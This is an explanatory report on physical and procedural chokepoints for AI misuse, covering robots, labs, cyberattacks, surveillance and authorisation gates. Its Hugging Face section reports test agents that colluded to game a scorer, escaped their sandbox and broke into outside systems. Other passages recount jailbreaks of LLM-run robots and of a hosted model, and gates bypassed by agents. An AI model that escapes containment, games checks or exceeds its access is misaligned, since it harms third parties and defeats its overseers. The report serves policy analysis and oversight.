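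Such a control would be hard to aim at robots alone. If each humanoid needed 3 kg of magnets, an illustrative figure, the 60,000 humanoids that TechNode's source forecasts for 2026 would need 180 tonnes, less than a thousandth of what China makes in a year. A government that cut off enough magnets to stop robot production would also stop much car production, and a smuggler could supply a robot factory with a few truckloads.

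Manufacturers can also do without Chinese suppliers if they are willing to pay more. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for an Optimus cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. That increase would ruin a company trying to sell cheap robots, but it wouldn't stop an army from buying them. By contrast, no buyer can get an equivalent of ASML's lithography machines, even at three times the price.

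Robots also lack most of the other properties that make AI chips a good chokepoint. Data centres full of chips draw enough power for outsiders to notice, whereas a humanoid charges from an ordinary socket and fits in a van. Inspectors can count robots, but the count doesn't measure what the robots can do, which changes with their software. Although two companies dominate, a newcomer can catch up quickly. AgiBot was founded in 2023 and had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, while ASML took decades to develop its best chipmaking machines.

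The parts therefore give China considerable power to raise other countries' costs, but they don't give anyone a dependable way to keep robots from a particular user.

### Certificates, licences and remote shutdown

Governments can still set conditions on the robots that companies sell openly, most familiarly through safety certification. An inspector who certifies a factory arm can assume that it will stop moving when someone cuts the power. A humanoid that loses power falls over and may land on someone, so standards bodies have had to start work on separate rules for robots that must balance to stay upright. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-related software from tampering and to get independent assessments of some safety functions that use machine learning.

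Certification mainly prevents accidents. An owner may still be able to use a certified robot for burglary. The certificate can also go out of date, because a new AI model may change how the robot moves and how much clearance people need. *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*, by the robotics executive Ono, makes this point about factories. Regulators could require a new test after each major update, but some robots' software changes every few weeks.

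Licensing would deal more directly with misuse. The United States already requires owners to register most drones that weigh more than 250 grams, and those drones must broadcast their identity and position in flight. Similar rules for robots would help the police trace one after a crime, unless the criminal had built it from parts or switched off the transmitter.

Remote shutdown allows a response within seconds, which few physical controls do. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya. They couldn't use it, because the dealer had locked the machines remotely.

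If a government can stop robots remotely, an attacker who steals that access can too. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control. An infected robot could then infect others nearby. A remote connection can turn thousands of separate machines into a single target, and the more robots a government can stop through it at once, the more an enemy gains by breaking into it.

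The danger of a robot's remote connection depends on what it lets an attacker do. An attacker who can only stop robots might halt a warehouse or a hospital's deliveries, but one who can install new software can make the robots attack people. Manufacturers could therefore keep the stop command separate from the update system and require a second organisation to approve updates. Neither measure helps if the owner disconnects the robot and installs other software.

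For now, AI companies can exert control more simply, because the two language models that lead the robot tests run on their developers' servers, where a developer can watch the commands and cut off a customer. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, says agents may soon be able to operate any robot with an internet connection, but it also notes that slow thinking and slow connections leave long gaps between commands. Those delays give companies a reason to move the models onto the robots. Once open-weight models are good enough, a robot's owner won't need the developer's permission.

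### The American ban on foreign robots

The United States has banned new models of some foreign-made robots. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The FCC's *FACT SHEET* (2026) defines these as mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines. The ban took effect immediately, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, but companies can still import models that the FCC has already approved.

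The ban rests on a national security finding that foreign governments could use the robots to spy on Americans or could take control of the robots remotely, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*. The Unitree flaw shows that the worry about remote control is reasonable. But a robot built in the United States can have the same flaw, and the ban doesn't restrict what its owner does with it. The ban mainly targets Chinese espionage and competition.

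It is also unlikely to slow the development of humanoids in China much. Chan quotes a Morningstar analyst who points to the size of China's manufacturing base and the opportunities in other export markets. American companies may have a harder time because many of the robot bodies that could run their software are built in China, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

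When the FCC listed foreign drones in December 2025, it included their critical components, according to the law firm Wiley Rein, whereas the robot fact sheet refers to devices. If American manufacturers can keep using Chinese motors and magnets, they will keep their costs down, but China will keep its leverage over them. ChinaTechNews' *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has already said it will retaliate if the ban goes ahead. Restricting magnet exports would be an obvious way to do so.

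### Why a body changes a model's risks

When a language model gives a wrong answer, someone usually has time to notice before it causes harm. If the same model controls a robot arm, a mistake may make the arm hit someone in the head. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the abilities that a model acquires from sensors and moving parts "embodiment gain". They argue that known faults, such as making things up or obeying cleverly disguised requests, can then become physical dangers.

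In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used an automated method to write prompts that got round the safeguards of three robots controlled by language models, including a Unitree robot dog. The method succeeded every time. The robots accepted instructions that included blocking an emergency exit and carrying a bomb to a target.

Newer models resist much better. In a test Google DeepMind published, with hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as normal requests, its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5%, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. 凤凰网科技 points out that the score is for Argon, not for the Gemini Robotics 2.5 model that moved the arms in the Mercedes trial. The score is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each new prompt had an independent one-in-200 chance of working, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 139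 attempts.

AI companies normally test a model before they release it, but they can't test it with every robot that someone might later connect it to. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes in September 2026, and it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge on the fifth try. A customer could connect a model to a more dangerous tool. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to share responsibility with others in the supply chain. For example, a manufacturer could limit a robot's speed and force, regardless of the model's commands.

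### Laboratories that need no skilled hands

Biological misuse is limited partly by the skill it requires, and automated laboratories are already replacing some of that skill. In work published in February 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, where robots mix liquids and measure the results. The model designed experiments to find a cheaper way of making a protein without living cells, then used the data from each round to design the next. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the previous best method.

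At a hypothetical rate of 100 mixtures a day, a technician would need 360 working days to prepare 36,000. Automation saves time by running many tests at once, but each reaction still takes as long as the chemistry requires. The project doesn't show that a robot could grow a virus for a novice, because it involved one harmless protein and a well-understood process, and people still had to prepare chemicals and load the machines.

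Some companies, known as cloud laboratories, sell competent laboratory work that a customer can order by sending a file. Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi warned in 2019 that this service could lower the barriers to making biological weapons. NTI has since proposed that contract laboratories and similar businesses check their customers, as DNA suppliers do. They could confirm who a customer is and whether the work fits the customer's stated purpose, then have a biologist review unusual requests.

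Checking orders at automated laboratories could reveal more than screening DNA sequences at suppliers, because a laboratory sees the whole procedure, including which cells the customer wants to use and what the customer is trying to measure. Each large automated laboratory could therefore become a small chokepoint. A careful attacker might divide the work among several companies, so the laboratories would need a way to compare suspicious orders without exposing their customers' secrets.

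The checks would not cover machines that people own. Schools and small companies already buy simple liquid-handling robots, and Google DeepMind tested its new robot model on pipetting, among other tasks. If a general-purpose humanoid learns to do careful laboratory work, an attacker won't need a cloud laboratory. Governments would then have to rely more on controlling DNA, pathogens and other materials.

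### Workers and soldiers who can refuse

People in power have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems and robots loyal to one leader could remove this check, because a small group could then seize power without persuading soldiers or officials to help.

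Companies also depend on their workers' consent. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Petitions and strikes put less pressure on a company whose AI agents write its software and whose robots run its warehouses.

Soldiers' ability to refuse illegal orders is an unreliable protection, since soldiers have carried out many massacres. Some writers on military ethics hope that machines would follow the laws of war more consistently than frightened or vengeful people, but they would do so only if whoever controls them wants the laws followed. When a commander gives an illegal order to a thousand soldiers, each can refuse separately, whereas a thousand robots running the same software will probably all obey or all refuse.

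Today's humanoid robots can't replace an army, but armed drones and ground vehicles are much closer to doing so. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only unmanned vehicles and drones. People still operated these machines remotely and could have refused, so the attack reduced the danger to soldiers more than it reduced the need for their consent. Fewer people will need to consent as each operator controls more machines.

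Robots also need people to repair, charge and supply them. Those people could refuse to work, but a ruler has to keep the loyalty of far fewer technicians than soldiers, and may eventually have robots that repair each other. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Outsiders would have to check that the training worked, and that nobody had given the systems a hidden loyalty or could retrain them later.

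Reluctant people also protect others by talking. An illegal plan that needs thousands of participants is likely to leak, giving courts, legislators and the public some warning, and each person who hesitates slows it down. A plan that needs only a few people and a fleet of robots may stay secret until the robots move. Governments that buy armed robots could replace some of that protection by requiring officials from several institutions to approve their use, and by keeping records that no single commander can erase.

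## Which harms never pass through a physical chokepoint?

Hacking, fraud, AI research and surveillance all use chips, but none has a late physical step where someone could block it, as DNA suppliers can by refusing an order. A hacker or fraudster can do serious damage with a computer and an internet connection. An AI company can create new dangers through experiments on its own servers, and a government can use AI to watch citizens through the phones they already carry. By contrast, someone who wants to start an epidemic needs genetic material, and a ruler who wants to do without soldiers needs armed machines.

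### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit software flaws, and some of its tasks were impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, found in about 1,300 records of the agents' work. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours, but they wrongly believed that the test's automatic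 scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. The most common reason they gave for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). They averaged roughly one action every 25 seconds over the five days from 9 to 13 July. By the end, they had taken control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

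Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, with the help of AI that looks for unusual activity, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert. Staff investigating the alert found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended.

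OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over a server that supplied software to the tests. They shut it down, made repairs and let testing resume on 7 July.

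After the June alert, OpenAI had two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, which was plenty of time to pause a test. It missed the chance because the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise that the agents' messages mattered. These dates come from OpenAI's account, which METR and Redwood did not check, but they are embarrassing for the company, so it had little reason to invent them.

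Chip controls wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was using computing capacity it was entitled to use. The company could stop the agents itself, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model involved.

### Automated attacks and slow repairs

Within a few months, criminals have also begun using AI for more of the work in cyberattacks. In May 2026 Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker with a tool that Google believed AI had developed to exploit an unknown flaw. By September attackers had used a group of AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). CyberInsider reported at the time that Google had still not seen AI run an attack from start to finish.

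*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. The attackers' system monitored updates to widely used software, identified the flaws they fixed, and attacked without waiting for a person. Its apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Based on comments in the code, Google thinks the attackers speak Russian, but it has not named a group or a government.

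The system ran partly on models that the attackers hosted themselves, so an AI company could have stopped only part of it by closing the attackers' accounts. It also left obvious traces, which should make such attacks easier to detect, though detection helps only if someone reacts quickly enough.

Defenders often have very little time to fix a software flaw before attackers exploit it. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026, on average three days after the flaw became public. Google's figures for earlier years, given in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, are measured from the release of a fix instead. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 7 in 2025, which means that attacks began, on average, a week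 before the fix was released.

Repairs take much longer. The credit rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Verizon's annual survey gives a median of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, and TechTarget reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited ones. If attacks start after three days, a typical organisation stays exposed for 40 to 84 days. This range is approximate because the companies studied different flaws, and Moody's used data from February 2026.

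AI has probably not caused most of this gap. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. The number of published flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026, but newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication was also slightly smaller than in 2025. Pogorelec reports that AI played an operational part in just 8% of the threat reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked, and that people still chose the targets in the documented cases.

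Garrity's data stop in June, before the autumn attacks. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase fits the evidence that attackers are starting to use AI for more than writing emails, though a single month could be a blip.

Criminals can also move faster by dividing up the work. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes groups that break into a network and hand it over to others, who may demand a ransom. In 2022 the median time before the handover was more than eight hours, so a security team that noticed the break-in could still act before the more dangerous group arrived. In 2025 the median was 22 seconds. That is too little time for people to confer, so defenders have to decide beforehand what their software may block by itself.

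The US cybersecurity agency has responded with a directive to make repairs within three days in the most urgent cases. Meeting that deadline would remove most of the delay that organisations control, but would not prevent attacks that begin before a fix exists.

### A research result that took effect in a day

An AI system can also weaken a security method without breaking into anything. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Its designers hoped it would resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard.

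Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the Mythos Preview model found a better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped the model organise its work. The attack cut the expected effort to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long to get the security they expected.

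Anthropic published the result on 28 July 2026, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic had told them privately in June, so they had at least four weeks to consider the decision, whereas a hostile discoverer would have given them no notice.

Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that earlier researchers had come close to the same attack, and that a person reached similar results later that week. AI may therefore have saved only a little time on this problem. But a company that can spend $100,000 on one method can spend as much on each of many others, including methods that few people have examined closely.

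People may then struggle to check the results. Mythos Preview took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it worked, and that month counts towards the response time. The attack on HAWK was easier to deal with because the researchers could run it and see it succeed, and because no products relied on HAWK yet.

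### Influence campaigns and fraud

AI can write a false news story in seconds, but persuading people to read and believe it takes longer. Suppose a foreign government uses AI to write 1,000 false articles and 100,000 social media comments in a day.

Most of the comments might go unread, because hardly anyone follows the accounts that post them. The government would then find it harder to reach a large audience than to produce text. It would have to get its articles into outlets that people already read, and any editor it approached might become suspicious.

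An AI company could close the accounts behind such a campaign if it noticed them, but it couldn't stop the organisers from switching to an open-weight model. The harm would also be hard to measure, since even a widely read article may not change anyone's mind.

The timing of a fake recording can matter more than how many people it reaches. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, someone published a fake recording in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The usual pre-election quiet period made it harder for the media to respond. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, but a correction that took three days would have come after the vote.

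Fraudsters also need to persuade people, and they often do it by phone. Kutscher reports that attackers got in through phone calls in 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigated in 2025, compared with 6% for email. He doesn't attribute the rise in phone-based intrusions to AI, but software that can imitate a voice and hold a conversation would let one criminal make many more calls.

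Most frauds eventually require a payment, which gives banks a chance to intervene, though they may have only hours before the thief moves the money on. In 2023 an FBI team tried to stop fraudulent transfers worth $758 million, and banks froze 71% of the money. Payment systems are mostly digital, but they have several properties of a chokepoint because banks can measure transfers, identify account holders and refuse customers.

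Small amounts are harder to catch. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, which allegedly earned him more than $10 million in royalties over seven years. Spreading the plays over so many songs kept any one of them from looking suspiciously popular.

### AI research inside companies

Much AI regulation applies when a company sells or releases a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that never reaches the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring safety tests before release would not have covered it.

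A company's private models can be more dangerous than its products. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, which is sensible in a test but risky if the test environment leaks. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the same test. The public version would have had those protections.

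Private research can also affect later models. Agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving each other messages in May. Some of the agents that devised a new way to do this in July ran on a model that had trained during that period. They may have learned the habit in training, though they could also have worked it out again. The behaviour appeared weeks before anyone outside the company could have known about it.

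The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies, not only OpenAI, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones. Few have caused known damage to outsiders, so their number is better evidence of how often containment fails than of how much harm has resulted.

Secrecy also shortens the warning that overseers get. Open-weight models currently match the leading closed ones after about four to seven months. If a company's private model acquired a dangerous ability three months before release, an overseer who heard immediately would have seven to ten months before anyone could download an equivalent. One who waited for the release would have only four to seven. Anthropic already credits AI with leading about a quarter of its research, and the lost months will matter more if AI helps each private model produce the next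 one sooner.

Unlike a fraudster, a company developing leading models needs data centres that governments can find, but only its staff can see which experiments are running there. For now, outsiders may have the best chance of early warning if researchers are free to report problems.

### Surveillance and administration

Governments have long been able to collect more information than they could read. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million people. AI could do much of this reading with little equipment.

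Suppose that a government wants a model to read the messages of 50 million people, and that each person sends and receives 2,000 tokens a day, or about 1,500 words. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads, so a day's messages would take

50 million × 2,000 × 2 × 8 billion = 1.6 × 10^21 operations

An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second can do about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day, so 46 of them would be enough. The population, messages and model are invented. A small model would make many mistakes, and video would take far more computing. But even ten times as many chips would fit in one room.

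The information is also already available, because phones record where people go, shops and banks record what they buy, and many cities have cameras. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision and other Chinese surveillance companies because of their role in repressing Muslims in Xinjiang. Such a rule can make new equipment harder to build, but it can't remove cameras already on the streets.

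AI could change how governments use this information as well as how much of it they can read. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer gave the head of the American tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury Secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. If software chose the targets and opened the investigations, officials might have no chance to refuse. A leader could remove this check by automating desk work, without needing any robots.

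A government could set up such a system within weeks if its agencies already shared their data, but would probably need much longer to gain lasting control of courts, elections and the press. It would still depend on police to arrest people and judges to convict them. Controlling chips offers little protection here, because the government that controls them may be the one misusing AI. Legislatures, courts and independent auditors would have to check how the government uses AI, which they can't do without access to the software's instructions and records.

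### How much hardware do these harms need?

These harms all need chips, so they don't escape physical control altogether. Whether it can catch them depends on whether they need enough chips to be noticed. The table compares the computing used in four cases. The HAWK figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the whole $100,000 was spent on chips, with an H100 renting for $2 an hour.

| Activity | H100s needed |
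|---|---|
| Run one copy of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model | 35 |
| Read the messages of 50 million people with a small model | About 46 |
| Find the attack on HAWK in 60 hours | At most about 830 |
| Train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days | About 32,000 |

The last of these needs a large data centre that outsiders can find. The others would be hard to distinguish from ordinary business use. Even the upper limit for HAWK is close to the 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent from one data centre without triggering the American licence rule, and the rule doesn't apply to most customers elsewhere.

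Chips still limit how many attacks someone can run at once. Moody's analysts say high computing costs and restricted access to the best models are holding back large automated campaigns, but Poireault reports that they expect these barriers to be temporary. Limiting the number of attacks also helps much less against an attacker who needs only one success.

### When slow equipment makes a digital attack worse

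Slow physical change usually gives overseers more time. After a cyberattack, though, it can work against the victim, who has to repair or replace machines while the attacker moves at the speed of software.

In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locks computers and demands payment, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and hospitals often can't update a scanner until its manufacturer approves the change. If a hospital keeps its scanners for ten years and replaces them at a steady rate, the average machine has five years of service left. A flaw that the manufacturer never fixes could therefore remain in use for years after it becomes public.

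The same problem would have made HAWK much harder to withdraw if manufacturers had already built it into bank cards or electricity meters. Its designers could abandon it by sending a message while it was still a proposal, but after that somebody would have had to replace the cards and visit the meters.

Electricity grids could suffer longer interruptions. In a 2007 test, US government engineers destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by sending it harmful commands. If attackers did similar damage to a large transformer, the utility might wait about two and a half years for a replacement at 2025 delivery times. Keeping a few spare transformers in a warehouse could limit the harm more than detecting the attack faster.

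Old equipment can also help restore service after a cyberattack. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. The outage might have lasted longer if remote controls had replaced the manual switches.

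## Can delays and permissions be built into digital systems?

Software has few natural delays, but the people who run it can add some. A bank can hold a large transfer until a second employee approves it, and a company can stop its AI agents from changing a live system until an engineer agrees. An authorisation gate requires this kind of approval, and often a waiting period, before a system may take a consequential action. Gates could give overseers of digital work some of the time that overseers of factories have during construction, if the delays are long enough and nobody can bypass the gates.

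### A simulation of gates

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much gates would slow a very capable AI. Each simulated agent starts with a long list of ideas, most of them useless. It picks one, spends a fixed time testing it, and keeps it if it improves the result. Some ideas become available only after others have succeeded. An agent's skill, b, is the chance that it deliberately picks the best available idea instead of picking at random. Skill doesn't affect how long a test takes.

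If a share r of the available ideas would work, the agent's next test succeeds with probability b + (1 − b)r. An agent with skill b1 therefore finds its next success faster than one with skill b2 by a factor of

M = [b1 + (1 − b1)r] / [b2 + (1 − b2)r]

With b1 at 0.9, b2 at 0.1 and r at 5%, M is 0.905 ÷ 0.145, or about 6.2. If every idea works, M is 1, because choosing well makes no difference. As working ideas become rarer, M rises towards its upper limit of b1 ÷ b2, which is 9 here.

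This ceiling comes from how Luuk defines skill. His agents can choose better tests, but they can't invent faster ones or design one experiment that answers ten questions. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption.

A test takes 1 time unit in the digital setting and 100 in the physical setting. A perfect chooser (b = 1) finishes in 9.4 units in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. Most of that gap follows from the test times Luuk chose, so it illustrates the effect of slow tests but is not evidence of how long real tests take.

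Luuk then adds ten gates at the steps that unlock the most other steps. Passing a gate takes 20 units in the digital setting and 500 in the physical one. The table shows the average time to finish.

| Setting | Skill 0.1 | Skill 0.9 | Advantage of the skilled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, ten gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
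| Physical, ten gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The 8.6 is higher than the formula's 6.2. Luuk puts the share of working ideas in these settings (r) at about 5%, but 0.5% would fit better. The effective share is probably lower because an agent can't test many of the good ideas until others have succeeded.

### Does a smaller advantage make anyone safer?

Luuk concludes that gates slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true of the ratio between agents' completion times, but mostly because adding the same delay to two unequal times always shrinks their ratio. If one agent needs 10 hours and another needs 90, adding 40 hours to both cuts the faster one's advantage from 9 times to 2.6 times. A delay can therefore shrink the ratio and still be too short to help anybody.

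In Luuk's digital setting, the gates delayed the less skilled agent by 56 time units and the skilled agent by 41, probably because the less skilled agent wasted some of its time at gates that led nowhere. The skilled agent with gates still finished well before the less skilled agent without them.

Overseers need enough absolute delay to respond. Suppose that a time unit is an hour, and that overseers notice the skilled agent as soon as it starts but need three days to stop it. The agent finishes after 10.5 hours without gates and 51.5 hours with them, which is still about 20 hours before the overseers can stop it. The gates would have to add more than 61.5 hours for the overseers to stop it in time, no matter how much they shrink the ratio.

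Gates also have to be on a route the agent needs, or they add no delay. Each digital gate adds 19 units to an ordinary test, so the skilled agent, which took 41 extra units, probably passed through only about two of the ten.

The simulated agents also can't bypass a gate, but real ones sometimes can, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Luuk accepts that his remedies fail if an agent bypasses them before anyone can react. He recommends approvals that depend on something outside the system, such as a physical key or a second person who confirms the request through a separate channel. An agent that takes over one employee's account would still lack the key or the second person's confirmation.

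But people can't approve every action. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion took about 17,600 actions in five days, and reviewing each for one minute would have taken a person 293 hours. Gates are therefore better suited to rare, consequential steps, such as granting administrator access, than to every command. Luuk expects that commercial pressure will remove even these approvals if they slow customers down.

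One objection to gates is that limiting the AI's intelligence might be simpler. In the digital setting, cutting skill from 0.9 to 0.1 adds about 80 units, twice as much as the gates do. Luuk replies that if AI improves very quickly, nobody could reduce its skill in time, and if it improves slowly, gates can work. This reply is incomplete because companies also have to install gates in advance, and they could just as well decide in advance not to use a model. His better argument is that a weaker model is less useful, whereas a gate affects only the actions it covers.

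### How the US government switched off Fable 5

Real gates vary much more than Luuk's. The US government used the bluntest one so far on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive security work.

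The order took effect immediately and covered both foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

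The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a White House adviser as saying that officials had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix or withdraw the model, and that he had declined.

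The jailbreak probably gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its own cheaper Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Fable 5's safeguards had other weaknesses. SiliconANGLE quotes a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute as saying his team got malicious answers to single questions within hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps.

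On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes had persuaded the government.

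The government acted three days after the models' release by skipping most of the usual steps, whereas it took eighteen months to replace its rule on chip exports. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence from now on.

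It is also uncertain whether the law allows this. The export rules cover the release of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question over the internet releases very little, since the user never sees the model's weights. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible for controlling the weights or particular dangerous answers, but less plausible for controlling all use of the model. He wants Congress to write proper standards for such orders. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

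The suspension disrupted a wide range of organisations. A British member of parliament complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to look for internal tools that called the models without anyone choosing them, for example because the software automatically switched to the newest version. It warned that foreign employees might be using the models indirectly through such tools. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix their own flaws lost access for two weeks.

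If Anthropic is right about the other models, the order barely delayed attacks, because an attacker could have switched to one of them. The order would have been much more valuable if Fable 5 had offered a dangerous ability that no other model had. The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a hosted model within hours, but not that it can judge when to do so.

A check before release would be less disruptive, since nobody depends on a model yet. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler has told Congress that companies now know the bureau can restrict models if they don't take part, which puts pressure on them to join.

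### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, two months before the order, Anthropic voluntarily withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. These partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company invited about 150 more organisations to join.

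Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. The model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious.

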